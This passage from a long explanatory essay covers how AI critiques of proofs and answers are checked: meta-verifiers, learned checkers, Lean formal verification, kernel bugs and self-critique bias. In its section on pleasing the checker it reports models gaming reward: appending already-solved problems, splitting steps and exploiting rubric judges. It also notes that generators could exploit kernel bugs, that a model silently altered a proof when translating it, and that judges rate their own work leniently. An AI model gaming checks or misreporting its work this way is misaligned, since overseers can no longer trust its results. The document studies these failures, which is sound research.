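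As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, so the critic needs new labelled examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The critic writes n independent analyses of a proof. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis reports a fault that a majority confirm, the label is 1. Otherwise, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

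Take n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2 (invented numbers), and three different proofs:

- Three analyses give the proof 0, and majorities of the five checks confirm two of them. That meets the threshold, so the label is 0.
- One analysis gives the proof 0, but only one of its five checks confirms the fault. The other seven analyses find nothing, so the label is 1.
- One analysis gives the proof 0 and all five checks confirm it, while the other seven analyses find nothing. One valid analysis is too few, so the proof gets no automatic label.

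A label of 1 means only that the checks confirmed no fault. If all eight analyses miss an error in a proof, the system labels the proof as correct, and the next version of the critic learns to accept that error. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Disputed proofs presumably dropped out of the data at that point, although the critic had the most to learn from them.

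### Whether meta-verification improved the criticism

After Shao and colleagues added meta-verification to the critic's reward, the average quality score of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs. The critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before, as one would expect if the change had improved its reasons without affecting its verdicts.

However, the meta-verifier itself awarded those quality scores, and the critic was trained to earn them. The average would also have risen if the critic had only learned what the meta-verifier scores highly. The average also includes analyses that reported no fault, which automatically get nearly full marks. If half the analyses reported no fault (a made-up share for illustration), an overall average of 0.96 would mean an average of about 0.92 for those that raised objections.

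Human experts provided some independent evidence. They checked the automatic labels, which "aligned well with expert judgments", though Shao and colleagues give no figure. Experts also graded the system's contest proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and kept refining the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or it reached 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the genuine faults in its proof.

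Training to satisfy the meta-verifier can't explain the contest grades, since people awarded them. But the graders judged the proofs, not the objections to them, and Shao and colleagues report no contest results for a system trained without meta-verification. By then there was also no separate second model. A single model wrote and judged the contest proofs, so the same errors could affect both roles.

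Kong and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. They trained a critic with a reward for its verdict alone, then tried a reward that also covered its reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the critic rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs with the first reward and 72.1% with the second. It accepted about the same share of valid proofs with each (65.5% and 66.1%). The improvement amounts to fewer than five proofs, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. Their meta-verifier could also compare each analysis with an expert's written record, which DeepSeek's could not.

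At the 2026 Olympiad, a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward for the generator but dropped the part that rewarded honest self-analysis. One of their models was trained on about 52,000 examples of meta-verification, among other material. But their contest system had no separate step to check critiques before passing them to the models that revised the proofs.

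The system was strict about accepting proofs instead of checking individual criticisms. Two models each judged a proof eight times, and all 16 judgements had to give full marks. In a test on 300 mostly difficult proofs, with a jury of three models from other companies deciding which were right, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Moshkov and colleagues defend the imbalance by arguing that a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection only delays it. So a gold-medal system can apparently do without checking individual criticisms, provided it can reject most of its correct proofs and keep trying.

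### Reviewing a critique without special training

A model can also review critiques without being trained for it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only instructions to existing models. The model writes a solution, improves it, and then produces a "bug report" that sorts problems into critical errors and gaps in justification. In an optional step, it reviews each item in the report and deletes mistaken complaints. It then revises the solution and repeats the process. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

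When the model disagrees with an item while revising, the instructions encourage it to make the disputed passage clearer. Huang and Yang compare this to an author answering a mistaken referee. This sensibly limits the damage from false objections, since a clearer explanation rarely hurts a correct proof.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2. Choosing the best of 32 attempts by the same models had earned between 21.4% and 38.1% of the marks. The models differ from DeepSeek's, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of training a meta-verifier, but it shows that training one was not necessary for that result. The review step's contribution is unknown. Huang and Yang had no figures for their critic's accuracy, only the impression that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes reported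 trivial gaps.

Sun and colleagues (2024) did measure the accuracy of their method, which splits a critique into single claims. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on whether a claim was true or false for about 89% of the claims in human-written critiques and 88% of those in model-written ones. A postgraduate who had not been one of the annotators scored 90% and 86% on a sample of claims. These critiques concerned tasks such as question answering and summarisation, which are much easier to judge than olympiad proofs. GPT-4 also did better when it first wrote its own reference answer, and without that step its accuracy on model-written critiques fell to 81%. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, by contrast, was told that it need not solve the problem.

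DeepSeek's scale is coarser, because it gives an analysis 0.5 whether one or four of its five objections are invalid. It also has no equivalent of Sun and colleagues' recall score, which penalises a critic for leaving out valid objections.

Another approach is to reward any critique that leads to a better revision, without checking the critique itself. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Critique-RL*, using a small model on school mathematics. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious, spoiling fewer correct answers but not getting many more wrong ones fixed. Rewarding it five times as much for correcting a wrong answer as for preserving a right one made it too aggressive. The critic did better when they first trained it to judge the original answer and then added the reward for a successful revision. Their method needs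 an answer key during training, and it can still reward a false objection that happens to prompt a better attempt.

### Learning to please the checker

The main objection to a learned checker is that a model trained against it may learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing better work. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes a crude case in which a model being trained on mathematics problems began to append an unrelated problem it had already solved. The checker graded the appended solution and gave perfect marks, while the model's accuracy on real tests fell to almost zero. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps.

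They prevented the first trick with format rules, such as allowing only one answer and nothing after it. Training against their best checker then produced an average accuracy of 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for training against the answer key. A learned checker can therefore work well for training, at least once people have found and blocked the obvious tricks.

Subtler failures are harder to block. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions while a checker model credited each answer for the points it contained from a list of what a good answer should include. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited points that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from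 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On an outside medical test, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger checker kept improving.

So a better checker greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Both checkers also failed in the same ways, for example by crediting a point when the answer covered only half of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar divergence, in which the training reward kept rising while an independent measure of quality began to fall. It proposes hiding a random part of the criteria at each training step, which makes simple templates less effective.

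Proof checkers can be exploited in the same way if they respond to how a proof looks. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) suggests that one trained judge improved mainly by recognising stylistic signs of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, and less by following the mathematics. A generator could get false steps past such a judge by justifying them confidently.

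Defenders of the approach reply that the checker can be updated during training. Shao and colleagues alternate between improving the critic and improving the generator, so that proofs that fooled one version of the critic can help train the next. *CARE* (2026) applies the same idea to written criteria, revising flawed ones and adding new ones as the model learns to exploit the old set. Rahman and colleagues kept their checker fixed, but they call this a limitation and propose training it alongside the generator. There is also some evidence that the two goals can stay aligned for a while. As Moshkov and colleagues trained their generator, its reward rose, and so did its scores from GPT-5.5, which was not used to compute the reward.

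Retraining helps only with errors that something detects. Generating many analyses of each proof will expose a flaw that the critic detects one time in ten, but not one that it never detects. Also, the new labels in DeepSeek's procedure are scores for proofs, and Shao and colleagues describe no similar supply of new expert judgements about critiques. The critic therefore keeps getting new cases while the meta-verifier's human examples stay the same.

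### Who checks the checker

If a model's criticism needs checking, so does the meta-verifier's verdict on it. A third model could review the meta-verifier and a fourth could review the third, but we would need a reason to trust each one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that even efforts to improve model checkers' judgement "still invariably trust the judge".

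In practice, the regress ends with people. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from scores that mathematicians had given to critiques, and it is reliable only as far as it applies their standards to new cases. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, relies on human work more directly. Working alone, the model rejected only 32% of invalid proofs for sound reasons. When it compared another model's analysis with experts' record of the errors, its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. A weak model can thus check criticism well once a person has recorded the errors, but a new proof has no such record.

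For new work, developers can audit a sample of the checker's decisions. If experts examine 60 randomly chosen objections that the checker confirmed and find that all 60 are real, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the confirmed objections are invented. They would need a separate sample of rejected objections to estimate how many real faults the checker rejects. Further training can make such an audit out of date even if the checker never changes. The weak checker in the medical experiment stayed the same, yet the share of new credits it gave wrongly rose by 26 points as training adapted the answers to it.

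Developers also cannot safely replace the experts with a panel of other models. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models as graders and found that they still fell short of expert-level agreement. At the 2026 Olympiad, the critics in Moshkov and colleagues' own system and the outside jury of three models both put the system's total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The entire difference came from two problems on which both sets of models credited proofs that earned one point out of seven.

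## The case for translating the reasoning into a formal proof

The official graders at the 2026 Olympiad had to read the proofs to discover that two sets of models had overrated them. Software can check a proof instead if someone first rewrites it in a formal language, in which every sentence has one fixed meaning. The software then applies fixed rules of logic, without relying on any model's judgement. A formal proof can show that a critic's objection is wrong by establishing the step the critic attacked, which complements a witness, since a witness can show that an objection is right.

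### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This paraphrases the mathematician Thomas Hales's definition in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. There are too many steps to check by hand, so people use a program called a proof assistant. Mathematicians' favourite is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

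A Lean user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from a fixed rule. For example, a proof can conclude that 12 is even from two earlier lines, one establishing that every multiple of 4 is even and the other that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel checks that the second fact has exactly the form the first one requires. If the proof used the fact about 12 to support a claim about 14, the kernel would reject it, no matter how confidently the accompanying text was worded.

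A proof can come from an unreliable source because the kernel checks it. If a language model guesses a thousand proofs and only one is valid, the kernel rejects the other 999, which wastes only time. Readers therefore don't have to trust the author, but they still have to trust the kernel, the axioms (statements the proof assumes without proving them) and the formal statement of the theorem. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so readers can see whether the author assumed the hard part.

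Most proofs also build on Mathlib, a shared library. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

### A proof that people believed before they could read it

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

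A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several separately written kernels had accepted the proof.

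The origin of the formal statement matters as much as the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis sixteen months before anyone proved it, and experts in number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition, so nobody could have changed the statement to suit the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

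On the day Alpöge released the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, several people used AI models to find problems in the draft and reported them within about eight hours. Someone has to read and judge each of those reports. The Lean proof needed no such debate, because a critic who disputed a step could only have been objecting to an axiom, the statement being proved, or a bug in the kernel.

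People still can't learn much from a formal proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to a 265-page guide that aims to explain the argument but rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), postdoctoral mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls belief in Lean-verified results basically an appeal to authority. That is a fair complaint from someone who wants to understand a theorem, but it matters less for testing an objection, where the user mainly needs to know whether the disputed step holds.

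### Proving the step that a critic disputes

Suppose an answer contains the step "n² is even, so n is even", and a critic objects that this does not follow. A program can translate the step into the formal statement that for every whole number n, if n² is even, then n is even. It then searches for a proof, which is easy to find here because an odd number times itself is odd. Once the kernel accepts the proof, the objection fails and the generator can keep the step.

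The proof doesn't settle every complaint about the step. A critic might mean that the answer should have explained why n is even, a complaint that Marro and colleagues would call an obscurity claim.

Now suppose the step is "n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4". The search finds no proof, and this time the critic is right. The number 2 is a counterexample, or witness, because its square is divisible by 4 but 2 is not. The kernel can check this witness as a proof that the step is false. The failed search alone doesn't show that the step is false, because a weak prover might have failed on the true step as well.

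Better provers would not remove this asymmetry. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some". Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that whenever a conclusion in this logic follows from its premises, it has a finite proof. A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will therefore eventually find one if the conclusion follows. If it doesn't follow, the program may run forever, and results by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 imply that no program can recognise every such case. A search that has run for a week without finding a proof therefore doesn't show that none exists.

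Some narrower kinds of reasoning avoid this problem. Procedures exist that always finish with a yes or a no for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", or for simple sums and comparisons of whole numbers. The arithmetic in the drug-trial reply is of this kind, but most mathematical arguments are not.

Even checking a finished proof can end without a verdict. When Sutherland ran a kernel called lean4lean on the Riemann proof, five of the 175,187 files hit its default step limit, and all five passed with a higher limit. Older versions of two other kernels returned no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A program that treated anything short of acceptance as a rejection would have reported that the proof was wrong.

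A sensible rule is to discard an objection when a proof establishes the disputed step, act on it when a counterexample refutes the step, and otherwise leave it unresolved. Take the earlier example of 100 objections, 70 real and 30 invented, and suppose each disputes a step of reasoning. If a prover can establish 70% of the valid steps, it removes 21 invented objections and no real ones, because an invalid step has no proof. That leaves 79 objections, about 89% of them real. In the same example, 91% of the objections the learned checker kept were real, but it discarded seven real ones. The prover's advantage depends on every formal statement meaning the same as the step it translates.

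### When the formal statement says something else

According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can confirm that a formal statement has a valid proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If the translation is stronger than the original step, a sound step may have no proof, and an invalid objection survives. If it is weaker, a proof may appear to refute a valid objection.

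Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the first kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean using its natural numbers, and the formal statement would compile and look right. But it would be false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

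A lecture for VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the original claim. The claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but the formal version covers only primes equal to 4. No such prime exists, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean accepts a one-line proof that has nothing to do with the claim.

A translated proof can differ from the original even when the statement is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) started with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, the model silently corrected the factorisation, and Lean accepted the result.

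Suppose a critic had objected to the factorisation. The objection would have been valid, but a checker that formalised the whole proof would have reported success and dismissed it. Formalising the disputed step avoids this error. Here, that step is the claim that the two expressions are equal for every x. The claim is false because when x is 0, one side is 1 and the other is −1.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, contains larger mismatches. In September 2026, the company published a proof that solutions can blow up under a smooth outside force, as both a paper and Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different argument.

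The formally proved theorem still holds, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the Lean code doesn't show that the paper's own steps are correct. If a critic said that the four-derivative bound was wrong, no one could use the cited Lean theorem to answer the objection.

Translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing it with the original would still require someone to judge whether the two texts match. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) notes that comparing arguments is also harder than comparing statements, because it requires comparing the structure of two proofs. A checker of objections can usually avoid that comparison by treating each disputed step as a small theorem with its own premises.

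### How much an impossibility result says about practice

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate faithfully in every case. In one of their examples, a textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

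The identity holds for any number r, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. If the polynomial is x + y − n, there is no such N, because x = n and y = 0 solve the equation for every n. Lean has a function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers and returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the identity even though the textbook's r is undefined in this case.

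A faithful translator would have to notice such cases and refuse. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can always do this once the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n. This holds even for a program that can consult a perfect solution to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no program can solve that problem in general.

They measure difficulty by how many nested limits a computation needs. With one limit, a program may keep changing its answer as long as it eventually settles on the right one. The halting problem needs one limit, since a program can answer "never stops" and switch if the other program stops. Deciding whether N exists needs two. They add more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N to construct cases that need three, four or any higher number. No fixed number of limits is enough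 for all these cases, which is what they mean by claiming that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

The theorem is about translators that must handle every text and always give an answer. It doesn't apply to one that can reply "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to give that reply. The obstacle in their example is also a gap in the textbook's mathematics, so even a human translator would have to settle whether N exists. Lean's library has another definition of the smallest such number, which requires a proof that one exists. A checker that insisted on this definition would correctly leave the remark unresolved until somebody supplied the proof.

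So the result rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary text. In spring 2026, a group at Meta reported that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. But Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who had looked at the results. For one book, the group reported formalising 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error.

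Besides checking that the translations compiled, Meta had checked whether they were faithful, mainly by using other AI models. Ordinary mistranslation is probably enough to explain failures on this scale, and it would worry a developer far more than the theorem would. Yet the same examples suggest a model can help when it has a specific mismatch to look for. Once the researchers had pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma, it found the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes.

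### Testing Lean code that an AI has written

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. This is weak evidence that formal checking catches mistakes, because if the retractions had fallen at random, there would have been about one chance in six that all three papers lacked code.

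Buzzard recommends asking four questions before believing that Lean has verified an AI's theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first question already excludes some of the OpenAI results. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than this, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

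Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The formal statement of a typical objection should be easier to read, because a single disputed step often uses only standard definitions.

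The second question can be hard to answer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The third question matters because a theorem in the code can have the right name but a different meaning. To check the Riemann proof, the Lean community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, and compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved.

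Buzzard had no reason to expect the OpenAI results to fail these tests, but nobody had yet run them on many of the papers.

### Bugs in the kernel

The fourth question seemed remote until July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in its kernel, which failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so anyone with this trick could have proved any theorem.

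Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. The disproof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda had a different bug, and the disproof exploited both. De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still useful, because the disproof needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its author had adapted that part from it.

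More bugs soon followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three further ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of these bogus proofs.

These were software mistakes, and none showed a flaw in the underlying logic. As for the logic, Hales reassures mathematicians that results can be carried between set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and a logic like Lean's. Lean's developers have since tried to rule out programming mistakes as well. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, and a compiler bug could still introduce errors,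 so the developers also produced a version in a second programming language. All six kernels that now come with Lean accepted a shortened, 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof.

All of the bugs required deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake in a model's answer is unlikely to trigger one. The bugs matter more in training, because a generator that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof is also rewarded for exploiting a bug in the kernel. Lean's guidance accordingly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for them.

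### Formalising ordinary reasoning step by step

Many critiques concern arguments that are not mathematics. A system can still formalise them one step at a time, translating each step along with the facts it relies on and then asking a solver whether the step follows. The drug-trial reply would come out roughly like this:

| Step in the reply | Formal version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 240 patients and 60% improved | total = 240; improved = 0.6 × total | Premises |
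| So 160 improved | improved = 160 | Contradicts the premises, which give 144 |
| The drug therefore works | works(drug) | Does not follow from the premises |

The second row is a clear success because the solver proves that the figures conflict. The third row gives only weak support to the critic's objection that the conclusion doesn't follow, because almost any everyday argument would fail in the same way. People leave out obvious premises. For example, "The shop closes at five and it is now six, so we can't buy milk there" needs the premise that nobody can buy milk in a closed shop. A checker that upheld an objection whenever a premise was missing would uphold nearly every objection of this kind.

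The translator could supply the missing premises, but the result would then depend on which ones it adds. If it adds "a drug works if most patients who take it improve", the solver proves the conclusion and a valid objection fails. If it adds nothing, the objection stands. The added premise is useful in itself, because a person can read it and see that it is false.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) argues that the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation is especially serious for reasoning in ordinary language. The model invents its own axioms for each problem, so it can choose ones that make the proof succeed, whereas in mathematics a shared library fixes most of the definitions.

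A stepwise system can also go wrong when its premises are inconsistent. Suppose it keeps the refuted claim "160 improved" as a premise for the last step. Its premises then contradict each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, the solver can prove both that the drug works and that it doesn't. The system therefore has to drop refuted steps and check that its premises are consistent before relying on them.

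Ambiguity causes trouble even for a careful translator. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that one sentence can have two faithful translations with different meanings. "Every patient saw a doctor" might mean that each patient saw some doctor or that they all saw the same one. A conclusion may follow from only one of these readings, so the critic and the generator could disagree about it and each be right under its own reading.

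To certify a whole answer, a system has to translate every step. If it translates each step faithfully 80% of the time, and failures are independent, it translates all of a ten-step argument only about 11% of the time. Checking an objection is easier because the system has to translate only the disputed step and its premises, and it would translate the step itself faithfully 80% of the time. This is a good reason to use formal methods on individual objections, even in subjects where nobody could formalise the complete answer.

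Formal proof still can't check some objections, such as the complaint that the drug reply breaches a principle against overstating evidence, because "overstating" has no agreed formal definition. In self-critique, the model that wrote the answer may also translate the reasoning, and if it misread the question, it can repeat that mistake in the formal statement, just as it can when writing a test.

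## Whether a model accepts its own errors when it checks itself

A model that misread a question may repeat the mistake when it simply rereads its answer for faults. If that usually happens, self-critique adds little, because the model will approve the errors it should catch. Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2024.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, recounts early doubts about whether models can correct themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues argued that a model gives poor feedback on its own reasoning unless something tells it whether its answer was right. That information helps a lot because it lets the model revise only its wrong answers and leave the right ones alone. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues (2024) attributed the weakness to models failing to notice their errors. Gladys Tyen and colleagues (2024)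 found that models could correct reasoning errors once they were shown where the errors were.

These doubts and nearly all the later evidence concern verdicts on answers. Their implications for critiques depend on the model's role. A critic that accepts its own wrong answer raises no objection for the checker to test. If the model is instead checking an objection to its own answer, it might reject a valid one because it still judges the answer correct.

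### The same error in the model's reply and in the user's message

A model that doesn't correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui designed a test to distinguish these cases. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains that sentence. In Tsui's example, the model leaves the error uncorrected in its own reply, but tells the user that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message.

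Tsui measures the gap like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On very easy questions of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when it was its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%.

Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average was 64.5%. The questions ranged from trivial tasks to multi-step mathematics containing real model errors. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same model corrects the same error when the user makes it. If a problem is too hard, accuracy is low in both versions, and dividing one accuracy by the other removes most of the effect.

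Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to find the mistake. But it hints that something is wrong, and every test item contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as models often did in the materials science experiment.

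Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In five common data sets for training ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two large collections of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics and the tests mostly were. The model therefore seems to have learned a habit more than facts.

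Models trained for extended reasoning had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to today's leading models, nearly all of which reason at length. Reasoning models often recheck their work, but *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier step. Those rechecks didn't necessarily fail, since most of the steps may have been right.

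Planted errors also differ from real ones, because a model may easily spot a mistake it would never make. Tsui therefore collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui reasonably treats this as a lower bound on unused ability, but the models still missed about nine in ten real errors. Presenting an answer to the critic as somebody else's takes little effort and is worth doing, but the critic will still miss most of the errors.

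### Favouritism or hard questions

Correcting an error mid-reply is a different task from judging finished work, and even strong reasoning models can be lenient when they judge their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate code patches it had written and ran software tests to see which worked. When the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation, a working patch outscored a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's own earlier reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. The leniency raised the scores of failing patches the most.

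In a related test on insecure code, telling a model who had written the code made little difference. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason longer did not consistently help either. In practice, it is therefore better to ask for a self-critique in a new conversation than as a follow-up.

A label saying who produced a piece of work can matter more when no test can show whether the judge is right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200 and then score the selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no text, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style. A set labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than one labelled as another model's, no matter who had chosen it. Without labels, the judges showed no overall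 preference for their own selections. This result adjusts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excludes two judges that each gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest of these studies to checking a single objection. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, such as whether a piece of code passes a particular test. A judge that wrongly answers "yes" would also reject a valid objection that the code fails that test. GPT-5 wrongly answered "yes" about 20 times as often on its own code as on code from unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.8 times as often. On another set of criteria, such as using no commas, only two of the twelve judges favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin.

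The figure of 20 overstates the problem. GPT-5 judged code correctly 97% of the time, so a few mistakes about other models' code can produce a large ratio. It also tends to fail on problems it finds hard, while weaker models fail on easy ones too, where the fault is easier to see. Pombal and colleagues report that some preference remains after they control for difficulty, but the figure of 20 includes both effects.

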